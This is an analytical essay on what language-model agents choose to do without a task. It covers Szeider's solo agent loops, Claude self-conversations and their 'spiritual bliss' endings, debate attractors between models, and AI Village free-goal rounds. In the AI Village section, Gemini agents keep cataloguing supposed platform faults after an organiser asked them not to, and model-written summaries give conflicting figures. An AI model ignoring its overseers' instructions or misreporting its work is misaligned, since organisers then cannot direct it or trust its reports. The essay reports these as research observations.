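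These findings are compatible with the differences Kwon and Zou found between families, because the two kinds of experiment leave different choices to the model. A request for a metaphor about time supplies the topic, so the model chooses only the idea. The chat template probably matters too. When Kwon and Zou repeated the request without it, 14 models gave more varied answers, including time as a mirror, an architect and a currency. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot with examples, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such plots of their own data captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Still, agents normally run with a chat template, so a group that combines several companies' models may have less variety than the number of companies suggests.

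### Comparing a group's proposals with the baseline

If an agent proposes a topic that fresh copies of its model often produce, the model's defaults are enough to explain the proposal. An agent running on GPT-OSS that suggests an algorithms project may have drawn on weeks of group discussion, but the suggestion isn't evidence that it did. A match doesn't rule out the group's influence either, since the group's history and the model's defaults may favour the same topic.

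A single departure from the defaults is also weak evidence. Nearly half of GPT-OSS's texts were about something other than programming and mathematics. Large groups make rare topics more likely still, even if the agents never communicate. If each of *n* agents independently proposes a topic with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model proposes a topic in 2% of runs, there is a 42% chance that at least one agent in a group of 27 will propose it, assuming the agents choose independently. The strangest idea from a large group therefore partly reflects the group's size. Chance would be a much weaker explanation if seven out of ten agents proposed the same 2% topic. Independent choices would produce that result less than once in a billion trials, so the agents' contexts probably shared something that the baseline runs lacked.

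The shared text could be a message from another agent, as when *Mind Viruses* had one agent spread a concern for whales. It could also be a log of past work or a role description. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a one-sentence role, telling models they were a poet known for unexpected imagery. This was one of the strongest rewordings, which reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

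The baseline has to use the same model, template and opening message as the group. Kwon and Zou's percentages would be a poor baseline for the AI Village because agents there receive instructions and a request to choose a goal. The topic labels also need to be equally specific for the baseline and the group, because a broad label like "programming" will match many proposals by chance, while "a guide to the Village's broken file sharing" will match almost none. A baseline built from single replies leaves out slow changes, such as topics drifting in a long conversation or a group's output narrowing over months.

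## One agent with a memory and no task

Counting single replies shows which topics a model starts with, but not which topics it moves to over many calls. Szeider kept the open prompt but ran each agent alone for ten rounds. Any topic in these runs came from the model itself or from text that the experimenter, the operator or the agent had put into the context.

### A loop with no stopping point

Szeider's agents had no task to complete, so the scaffold kept restarting them in cycles:

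1. The scaffold calls the model with the system prompt and the history of the run so far.
2. The model reasons in text and can call tools.
3. The model closes the cycle with a reflection and a plan, following a template. The system prompt describes this text as a private note to itself.
4. The scaffold feeds the note into the next cycle, where it does the job of a user's request.

Only the first cycle is therefore fully open. An agent that ends cycle 1 planning to read about ant colonies starts cycle 2 with something close to an assignment.

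The agents had two kinds of tool and could not run code. A memory store let them save a text under a name and later read, list, search or delete it. A message tool let them write to a human operator, whose answer came back as the tool's result. The operator could not write first. The scaffold also compared closing notes across cycles and advised the agent when the notes became too similar, but this rarely happened in runs of ten cycles.

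According to the system prompt, the agent received its full message history at every cycle. If so, its context already contained most of what it had saved, so wiping the memory store alone might have changed little.

### Eighteen runs, three patterns

Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The agent built projects in seven runs ("systematic production"), studied its own processes in four ("methodological self-inquiry"), and theorised about its own nature in seven ("recursive conceptualization").

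| Model | Temperature | Built projects | Studied own processes | Theorised about own nature | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

The projects included a personal knowledge management system by GPT-5. In one of the self-study runs, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its self-description from memory first, so it revised the experiment to predict types of action instead. One of the theorising agents, which ran on Opus, started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

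The boundaries between the patterns are unclear. One Opus agent ran experiments on forgetting, which sounds like self-study, but Szeider classed the run as theorising. A Grok agent engineered emotions as memory functions, and he classed its run as a project. He also derived the categories from the same 18 runs that he sorted into them.

Even so, the split by model is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random among the six models, three or more models would have three matching runs only about 1% of the time. But the weights alone may not explain the difference, because each model also had its own temperature and limit on output length.

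### From ant colonies to an algorithm

One o3 run began with a vague aim and ended with a piece of software. The right-hand column below traces each step to earlier text, as far as Szeider's account of the run allows.

| Cycles | What the agent produced | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | An aim, to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", and an outline on emergent behaviour in ant colonies | The aim repeats a phrase from the system prompt. The ants have no known source in the context. |
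| 3–5 | The idea of a "negative pheromone", then pseudocode for a new algorithm | Its own analysis of how ant-inspired algorithms fail |
| 6–7 | A mathematical model with two paths, and a link to reinforcement learning | The pseudocode, and a comparison with reinforcement learning in cycles 3–5 |
| 8–9 | A plan for a test in a simulated grid, and a Python script | Its claim in cycles 6–7 that negative pheromone could act as a safety shield |
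| 10 | A list of four bugs and a plan to fix them | The script, which it checked by reasoning through it |

Ant colony optimisation, the method the agent started from, finds good routes by imitating ants. Simulated ants leave a virtual scent, or pheromone, on the paths they take. Better paths collect more of it and attract more ants, while evaporation gradually removes the effect of old choices. The agent added a second scent to mark bad paths. Its notes describe dividing by a term that grows with this negative pheromone, so a path's score would be:

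score = ordinary attraction / (1 + τₙ^γ)

Here τₙ is the amount of negative pheromone on the path and γ controls how strongly it repels. In an invented example, a path has an attraction of 6 and two units of negative pheromone. If γ is 2, its score falls to 6 / (1 + 2²) = 1.2, so the ants would prefer an unmarked path with an attraction of 3.

From cycle 3 onwards, every step has a plausible source in the agent's own earlier text. The previous eight cycles explain why a model with no task was writing a safety-test script for simulated ants in cycle 9. The choice of ants is harder to explain. Ants may be one of the model's default topics, or the phrase "continuous exploration" may make them more likely.

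The tracing has a weakness, because it relies on one text resembling another. A fresh copy of o3 asked about ant algorithms might also bring up reinforcement learning, so the agent may not have needed its earlier notes for that step. The agent also never ran the script, and the run ended before it had fixed the bugs.

### What the prompt and the operator contributed

Szeider calls the patterns spontaneous and claims in the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) that "whatever emerges comes from the model". Both descriptions are doubtful, because the system prompt required each agent to choose a topic and described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration".

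The prompt also gave the agents a subject. It describes the agent's own situation and doesn't mention ants, software or mathematics. In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent made itself the main subject, which was almost the only subject its context described. The OpenAI models received the same description and built projects instead, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. It could still have made the other models more likely to write about themselves than a prompt about an empty workshop would have.

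Szeider reports that structured loops of reflection and planning emerged spontaneously in all the agents. This finding probably comes from the scaffold, which passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflection and planning, so every agent would have shown some such structure.

The operator influenced some runs too. The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own actions had first asked about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator later gave it examples of emergence and mentioned the controversy over whether emergence occurs in AI. The agent used these exchanges in a description of itself, and its experiment tested a prediction based on that description.

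An Opus agent changed direction after the operator challenged a connection it had drawn with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Later it asked what would count as winning in their interaction, and the operator replied that the game could not be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent spent the end of the run on how finitude creates meaning. The operator's replies were short and came only when the agent asked, but each added text to the agent's context.

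The operator is a weaker explanation for the projects. The o3 agents sent fewer than one message per run on average. The topic of emergence also appeared in the ant-colony and Opus runs, so several models may tend to produce it, and the operator's wording may only have strengthened that tendency in Gemini.

### Three runs at a low temperature

Szeider calls the behaviour of GPT-5, o3 and Opus deterministic because all three runs of each model followed the same pattern. Three matching runs are weak evidence of determinism. A model that builds projects in only 37% of its runs would still build them in all three runs about 5% of the time.

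The temperatures make the agreement less informative still. If a model gives token *i* a probability pᵢ at temperature 1, the probability at temperature *T* is:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Lower temperatures exaggerate whatever preference the model already has. Suppose a single token determines a model's first decision, with a 60% chance of leading to a project and a 40% chance of leading to philosophy.

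| Temperature | Chance that one run builds a project | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.1, a mild preference would look like a fixed trait. Topic choices depend on many tokens, so the size of this effect in these runs is unknown.

Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run, although it ran at temperature 0. Szeider suggests that its training may be more balanced. Commercially served models also show small variations even at temperature 0. These may also have led to different first notes, each of which then shaped the rest of its run. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 with 30 or more runs per model would give a much better estimate of how stable the patterns are.

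The design also cannot separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its history, since no run began with another run's memory. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each agent's history to all six models, but only asked them to rate how much conscious experience it indicated. Having a different model continue choosing topics from that history would have tested the history's effect.

### One agent is enough for selection

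Despite these problems, the runs support the narrower conclusion that a single agent will propose topics when its prompt calls for them, so selection does not require several agents. The runs do not show whether a group would choose different topics from those its members would choose alone. They also provide little evidence of initiation. For example, no agent asked for expanded capabilities, a request that would have gone beyond what the prompt called for.

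No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment with 2026 models. Szeider's slides from March 2026 still rely on the original 18 runs. Carrigan's *What do LLMs do when they are left alone?* describes an informal trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to do anything, produced a piece of interactive art, and GPT-5.4 Pro produced a poem. One reply from each model is too little to compare with runs of ten cycles.

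The nearest successor, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), is a larger experiment with a different set-up. The researchers gave each of 13 agents its own copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours without a task. A program started each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever the agent stopped, sent a message asking it to continue. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. The researchers also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6.

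The Opus agents started identically, but their activities diverged. They built towers, climbed hills, invented sports and tested the island's physics. One agent drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It read its list of earlier shapes and picked one that was missing, such as a sailboat to accompany an anchor. Its notes influenced its choice of topic mainly by ruling out what it had already done.

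Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of such notes directly. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and almost all the agents had recorded this trick. When the researchers deleted every mention of it from one agent's files and asked the agent to build towers, it built an average of two instead of six. Its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that notes affect what an agent can do, but it doesn't show how they affect what an agent chooses to do, because the researchers made these edits before assigned tasks rather than before free time.

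The prompt in this experiment also encouraged activity through a persona file that described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file to see how much it mattered, but they also shortened the system prompt, so the comparison cannot isolate the persona's effect.

A lone agent running on a smaller model can choose a narrow range of tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent running on Qwen3-4B to set its own tasks and gave it a notes file that persisted between runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for spotting square numbers. The researchers attribute these choices to common exercises in the training data. The agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to. If it failed to record a finished task, it often proposed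 the same one again. Storing the task, action and outcome together produced the most varied proposals.

The island experiment also bears on why coding assistants wait to be asked. Its agents were ordinary coding assistants, mostly Claude Code, that kept their default instructions. Cloos and colleagues added a memory, a simulated body, some further instructions and a program that kept giving the agent turns. With those additions, assistants that normally wait for a request spent hours stacking cubes and drawing butterflies.

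Unlike Szeider's agents, these could decline a turn, although their instructions discouraged it. Some occasionally responded to several requests to continue by sending only a full stop and doing nothing on the island. The researchers label this resting. Comparing the number of these empty turns with the number in which an agent began a new activity would give a rough measure of initiation.

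## Two copies of a model in free conversation

In Szeider's runs, each new cycle opened with a note the agent had written itself. If a second copy of the model writes that text instead, the two copies are having a conversation, and either can supply the topic. Anthropic has tested pairs of its Claude models this way and reports the results in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing new models.

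Typically, a program runs such a conversation in four steps:

1. It gives two instances of the same model an open instruction, such as "You have complete freedom".
2. The first instance writes an opening message.
3. The program passes the message to the second instance as if a user had sent it, and the second instance replies.
4. The program passes the reply back in the same way and continues until it reaches a limit, usually 30 turns.

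In a free conversation between two copies of a model, each copy acts as the other's user. A human user normally wants something done and returns to it when the conversation wanders, but here neither copy has a task to return to. The copies also have to reply every turn unless the researchers give them a way to stop, so the set-up tests which topics they choose, not whether they would speak unprompted.

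### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic text. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in.

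Word counts from 200 conversations support this description. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less informative. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. These shorter conversations also covered consciousness and gratitude but typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

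Giving the model a task did not always prevent that stage. In automated safety tests that assigned Opus 4 a task or role, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. The tests lasted a fixed number of turns, and the auditing model kept talking after it had finished its job, so some of these conversations may have reached that stage only after the task was over.

### Later Claude models

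Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, using different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and recorded each conversation's main topic and how it ended.

| Measure | Content | Model | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | Consciousness | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% |
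| Main topic | Consciousness | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Under 5% each |
| Main topic | The conversation itself | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% |
| Main topic | How far the exchange is a performance | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% |
| Main topic | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience | Mythos Preview | 50% |
| Ending | Spiritual bliss | Claude Opus 4.1 | 32% |
| Ending | Spiritual bliss | Models from the 4.5 generation onwards | 0% |
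| Ending | Exchanges of single emoji | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% |
| Ending | Exchanges of single emoji | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% |
| Ending | Circular talk about being unable to finish | Mythos Preview | 55% |

With 200 conversations, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 72% and under 5%.

The 72% for Sonnet 4 and the earlier 90% to 100% for Opus 4 measure different things. The earlier figure is the share of conversations that soon moved into a broad group of subjects, however long they stayed there. The later one is the share in which consciousness was the main topic. A conversation that spent its first five turns on consciousness and the other 25 on poetry could count towards the earlier figure but not the later one. The models and instructions also differed.

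The narrower categories probably exaggerate the change between generations too. Mythos Preview most often opened by expressing curiosity about its own experience and asking how the other instance felt. The 2026 comparison puts such conversations in the "uncertainty" category, but the 2025 description would have counted them as talk about the nature of the model's own experience. The clearest differences between Mythos Preview and Opus 4 are therefore in tone and in how the conversations ended.

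All the topics in the table concern the instances themselves or their exchange, and the set-up gave them little else to discuss. In the published openings, the instances mention that their partner is another AI, so they evidently knew or guessed this. The situation suggested a subject, as Szeider's system prompt did, even though the instruction didn't name one.

More than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the instances discussing why they could not finish. This topic probably came directly from the scaffold, which kept the conversations going by prompting for replies until turn 30. In one conversation, they debated whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it together, and then exchanged goodbyes and emoji over several turns.

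In some conversations, the models began with a small task or question they had invented, but they dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic reports that all the models lacked direction when nothing outside the conversation gave them an objective. By contrast, many of Szeider's agents, which worked alone and wrote notes to themselves, kept a project going for ten cycles. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differed, but it suggests that notes may help sustain a project more than a conversation partner does.

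It is unclear whether these patterns hold for newer models. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) list no section on self-interactions in their tables of contents.

### How a small tendency can take over

One explanation of the spiritual endings is that small biases accumulate, because each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, credit this argument to the writer Scott Alexander. If every message were 5% warmer than the one before, the warmth would more than quadruple in 30 turns, although no single reply would look unusual.

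A topic can also take over without any such escalation, provided that a conversation enters it more easily than it leaves. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a conversation starts on another subject and has a 5% chance per turn of moving to consciousness. Once there, it has a 1% chance per turn of moving away. If pₜ is the probability that the conversation is about consciousness after *t* turns, then:

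pₜ₊₁ = 0.99pₜ + 0.05(1 − pₜ)

Starting from p₀ = 0, this gives:

pₜ = (0.05 / 0.06) × (1 − 0.94ᵗ)

| Turns | Share of conversations about consciousness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 29% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 100 | 83% |

The long-run share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%. The same model would raise the topic in only one in twenty single replies, but would seem nearly obsessed with it to someone who read only the ends of long conversations, even though its tendencies hadn't changed.

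Suppose a human user keeps returning to a task, which raises the chance of leaving the topic from 1% to 20% per turn. The long-run share of turns spent on the topic falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, even though the model is as likely as before to raise it. This may partly explain why people who use a model for work rarely see the behaviour that appears when two copies talk freely.

The example fits Opus 4's spiritual endings better than its interest in consciousness. At these rates, only 29% of conversations would have reached the topic by turn 7, but nearly all of Opus 4's conversations reached consciousness quickly. In one published conversation, one copy asks in the first message what kind of consciousness the other AI has. A default topic, made more likely by the situation, explains this better than slow accumulation. The spiritual text came later and was usually missing from conversations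 that ended after about seven turns, as the accumulation argument would predict.

Accumulation may not require a second participant who contributes ideas. In another test, Anthropic had a user repeatedly send Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model usually started a story, a newsletter or something similar, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story had eleven animals on a quest to defeat a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The user contributed no plot, so the model was building almost entirely on its own earlier replies.

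Neither the repeated greetings nor the conversations between two instances included a task, but the greetings led to animal stories, while the conversations led to discussions of uncertain experience. The stories often touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard, so some themes may have appeared in both. Still, the contrast suggests that the partner's messages strongly affect what a model writes about, which is another reason not to treat the subjects from one no-task experiment as a complete list of a model's interests.

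### When the two models differ

In a group of different models, such as the AI Village, one model might draw another towards its own habits. Ko and Geiping studied this by running 20-turn debates with seven models on 20 controversial social and policy topics. Some debates were between two copies of the same model and others between different models. One side had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it, and each received reasons for its position.

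These debates started from set topics, so they cannot show which subjects the models would have chosen. Ko and Geiping also deliberately removed much of the subject matter from their analysis. Like Jiang and colleagues, they converted each message into a list of numbers, but they then subtracted the average for all messages on the same topic. The remaining numbers mostly reflect how a model argued, including its tone and framing.

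When each model debated a copy of itself, the messages from different models began in a similar region of this numerical space, then moved apart as each model tended towards its own region. Ko and Geiping treat that region as the model's attractor. They found the same pattern when they gave both sides a neutral role. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar places.

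One of their statistics is weaker evidence of separate regions than it appears. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of its own final messages. They interpret a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models in this part of the study exceed it. But the score can be rewritten as:

score = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

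Here W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets of messages, and *D* is the distance between their centres. The score cannot fall below 1, even if the two sets overlap completely. Two models with identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The repeated runs and the neutral-role test are better evidence that the regions exist, although much of it consists of plots.

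To measure influence, Ko and Geiping compared where each model ended up in a mixed debate with where it ended up when debating itself. If *s* is a model's endpoint with itself and *m* its endpoint in the mixed debate, the pull on model A from model B is:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means that A did not move in B's direction, and a pull of 1 means that it moved as far in that direction as B's endpoint. Convergence is a separate measure, the percentage by which the distance between the two endpoints shrank.

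To illustrate the difference, suppose positions lie on a straight line, and A ends at 0 when it debates itself while B ends at 10 when it debates itself. In a mixed debate, A ends at 2 and B at 5. A has moved 2 of the 10 units toward B, a pull of 0.2, and B has moved 5 units toward A, a pull of 0.5, so A influenced B more than B influenced A. The distance between them has shrunk from 10 to 3, a convergence of 70%.

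In the real debates, the models converged by 23.6% on average but remained distinguishable. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged most, by 68%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in their separate debates.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least towards its partners, with an average pull of 0.27, and each of its five partners moved towards it more than it moved towards them. The difference was large with Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, smaller with Grok, and close to zero with Qwen 3.5. The other four partners also moved towards Qwen more than Qwen moved towards them. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, but GPT-4o mini is its only partner in the reported pair results, so there is little evidence that it is the most malleable model.

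On average, every model moved further sideways than towards its partner, so the models did not simply meet somewhere between their usual positions. Nemotron, for example, moved strongly in Haiku's direction, but the distance between the two shrank by only 4%.

Some of the measured pull would also appear even if the partner had no influence. If a model's debate with itself happened to end at an unusual point, a repeat would probably end closer to the model's average, and the formula would tend to count part of the difference as movement towards the partner. A model whose debates vary more from run to run could therefore look more malleable than it is.

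A separate analysis of conversational habits gives further evidence of this influence. A language model scored each message for eight traits, such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. Haiku scored highest for commentary, at 0.33 out of 1, followed by Qwen at 0.12. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did when debating copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners more flattering.

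An influential model could therefore spread its way of talking through a mixed group. It is unknown whether it would also spread its preferred topics, because every debate in the study had a topic fixed from the start.

### Character, accumulation or preference

Claude's recurring subjects and endings could come from a character that training produced, from biases that build up over many turns, or from the model's preference for certain conversations. These explanations are compatible. For example, training could make a model slightly more likely to express gratitude, and a long conversation could amplify that tendency.

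The evidence that training affects these conversations is strong. Given the same kind of instruction and the same number of turns, different Claude models chose different topics and ended their conversations differently. Haiku tended to discuss the conversation itself in both Anthropic's free conversations and Ko and Geiping's policy debates, so this tendency does not depend on one prompt. Szeider's Opus 4.1 agents, which ran alone, also wrote about their own nature, so models do not seem to need a partner to take up that subject.

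Anthropic says the spiritual state emerged without intentional training. Training could still have caused it, because rewards can have side effects, as OpenAI's goblins showed. The comparison between models cannot identify which training data or rewards were responsible. Anthropic also leaves open whether the differences between models are personalities in a meaningful sense or only trained habits of style.

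The case for accumulation is strongest for the late stages of a conversation, but accumulation does not always happen. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies of a model a neutral role, the copies' stated opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing steadily more extreme. Opinions may behave differently from warmth or spiritual language, so this result limits the argument but does not refute it. A direct test would need the rates at which conversations enter and leave each topic at each turn, which the system cards do not include.

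The evidence that Opus 4 prefers these conversations is mixed. When Anthropic showed it transcripts of them, it called the conversations valuable and concluded that they should continue. But the transcripts were full of enthusiasm, and the model may simply have continued in the same tone. When the instances could end their conversations, they usually stopped before the spiritual stage, which is evidence against a strong preference for reaching it.

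In a separate test, researchers had Opus 4 choose repeatedly between two tasks. It favoured tasks that let it choose the content over tasks that prescribed it, but it showed no consistent preference between topics. The topics were broad categories such as science and the humanities, so the test could have missed a specific preference for discussing consciousness. Anthropic could check for one by introducing another appealing subject partway through a conversation about consciousness and seeing whether the model returned to discussing consciousness when doing so had some disadvantage. The option to end a conversation let the instances leave, but it didn't give them a competing topic to choose.

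## The AI Village: a group told to choose its own goals

In Anthropic's free conversations, each copy of Claude had little to work with except the other's messages. Agents in the AI Village also have computers, notes and months of shared work, so one of them can pick a topic and build a website about it within a week. Observers can therefore see where a choice came from and whether the agent acted on it.

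### How a choice stays in an agent's context

Each agent has its own email and GitHub accounts, according to the AI Village FAQ. Before every action, the scaffold gives the model basic instructions, a reminder of the current goal, the agent's memory, the latest group chat, and the agent's recent actions. About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember, adds this text to the agent's memory, and starts a fresh context. If the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

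In most weeks, the organisers set the goal and repeat it in the reminder. In a free week, they can only remind the agents to choose a goal, so an agent's choice probably lasts only if it appears in the agent's memory or the chat.

### What the organisers asked for

The Village has had free periods since May 2025, at first as short holidays between goals. Three later rounds have fuller records.

The round of 6 October 2025 involved seven agents and lasted 15 hours over five days. The organiser let them work alone or together but suggested that they not all pick the same goal. He ruled out projects that involved creating documents or spreadsheets and asked the agents not to track or report supposed bugs. He also wanted each agent to state its goal at the start of every day to help viewers follow along. As a side effect, this brought the choice of goals back into the chat each morning.

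On 8 December 2025, when the agents had just finished a project on forecasting the effects of AI, the organiser told them to pick "something entirely new" and record this instruction in their memories. The organiser also suggested that they clear their inboxes.

On 16 February 2026, another organiser invited the agents to wrap up their park clean-up and then choose something new and different. She urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". The earlier messages were less explicit, but in October the organiser stepped in midweek to tell agents to stop waiting around. Kozobarich reports that the Village eventually needed automatic messages to prod idle agents. All three rounds therefore provide much more evidence about how agents choose goals than about whether they would start on their own.

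The table lists the main choices in AI Digest's summaries. Grok 4 was also in the October group, but its choice isn't in that week's summary.

| Round | Agent | Chosen goal | Outcome by the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Generative art | Six artworks |
| October | o3 | A bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day | Still failing because of formatting errors |
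| October | GPT-5 | An archive of AI research papers | In progress |
| October | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An automated news tool | Abandoned for a manual digest, which it finished with a person's help |
| October | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Data visualisation | An interactive graph of AI papers |
| October | Claude Opus 4.1 | A survey of online learning platforms | The survey, a policy framework, a history of the Village and a timeline of AI |
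| December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | A dashboard of Village activity | Built |
| December | Claude Opus 4.5 | Philosophical correspondence with people | Exchanges with several people and a published essay |
| December | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Clearing their inboxes | Apparently completed |
| December | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | Catalogues of supposed computer faults | Abandoned after the organiser corrected them |
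| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | A toolkit for community clean-ups | Built, followed by a handbook and a timeline of Village history |
| February | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A guide to community action | Built, but a planned email to volunteers failed |
| February | GPT-5 | A checker for calendar files | Released |
| February | DeepSeek-V3.2 | A dashboard of agents' contributions | Built |
| February | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A tool for sending email | Not working |
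| February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Essays on problems in groups of agents | 52 essays |

The details in these model-written summaries are not always reliable. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) and *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) cover the same four days in February, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both. Both describe a shared log of events in the Village's history that ended the round with 487 entries, but one gives the total at the end of the third day as 413 and the other as 93. They also credit different agents with the same diagram of who had worked with whom. A broad statement that an agent built something is probably more reliable than the numbers attached to it.

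### Choices that continued earlier work

Agents often continued old work when nobody told them to drop it. During a holiday in July 2025, when they could do whatever they preferred, they spent two days fixing the merchandise shops they had built for the previous goal, according to AI Digest's timeline.

In October, some of the work came from an earlier week of personality tests. GPT-5 prepared a chart that needed results for all seven agents, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to supply the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reorganised chapters of *AI Village Chronicles*, fiction that the agents had started during the week of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined the Village on 30 September, after that week had ended, yet it spent part of the October round completing a personality test of more than 100 questions. It had no memory of the original project, so it probably learned of the subject through the chat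 or a request from another agent.

The instruction to pick something entirely new makes the December round harder to interpret. An agent that changed subject may have been following the instruction, so the change is not evidence that its history had little influence. Its history could even have helped it change, because an agent needs some record of its past projects to know what would be new. The agent that drew a different figure each session on Cloos and colleagues' island used its notes this way. Returning to an old subject is more informative in December than in other rounds, because it went against the instruction.

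Gemini 2.5 Pro did return to an old subject, supposed faults in the platform. It had documented them during the free week in August, and in October the organiser had asked agents not to do so. In December, it and Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless produced elaborate catalogues of faults, with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and a measure called the "Friction Coefficient" (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). After the organiser corrected them, one of the agents concluded that documenting the faults was a waste of time. In February, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to get its email tool working and wrote up the failures under the heading "the Friction Coefficient".

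A fresh copy of Gemini might also complain about its computer, but it would be unlikely to invent the same term. The phrase probably survived in the agent's memory or in Village records that it read. Its reuse is some of the best evidence in these rounds that history shaped an agent's work, although history explains the wording better than it explains the original interest in faults.

In February, the opening message included some of the history. It mentioned the park clean-up, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote general guides to community work based on that project. It also announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and eight agents then wrote farewell messages, essays on retirement and a collection of lessons from that model's 293 days in the Village. An agent could have written about either subject without consulting its memory.

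Many of the other February projects were about the Village. Agents built a "Time Capsule" of its history, an operations handbook and the event log. In June 2026, organisers gave one group the open instruction "Surprise each other!", and the agents made portraits of one another, a crossword and imagined letters from moments in the Village's past. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) quotes an agent describing this as "the village becoming its own subject". The instruction encouraged the agents to write about each other, and Szeider's agents often made themselves the subject even when they worked alone, so agents may tend to write about themselves by default. The content depended more on the group, since no model could compile a log of the Village's first 325 days without the Village's records.

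### Choices that followed another agent's message

A project from August 2025 offers an unusually clear view of a topic forming in conversation. Organisers had given the agents a way to ask people to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to suggest uses for it. Kozobarich describes what happened next:

1. Claude Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a scavenger hunt as a more practical version.
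3. Other suggestions added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a story passed between continents.
4. o3 began a flowchart for handling the data.

The agents praised each other's additions, and within five minutes they had a plan called the Global Data Mosaic. Each suggestion was a response to an earlier one, so the plan came partly from the exchange. But a single agent asked to keep improving its own idea might have expanded it just as much.

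The plan did influence the agents' work. They spent a holiday that month trying to build a smaller version that collected environmental data and photographs. They lost two full days because most of them could not open the submission form until a person found the correct link.

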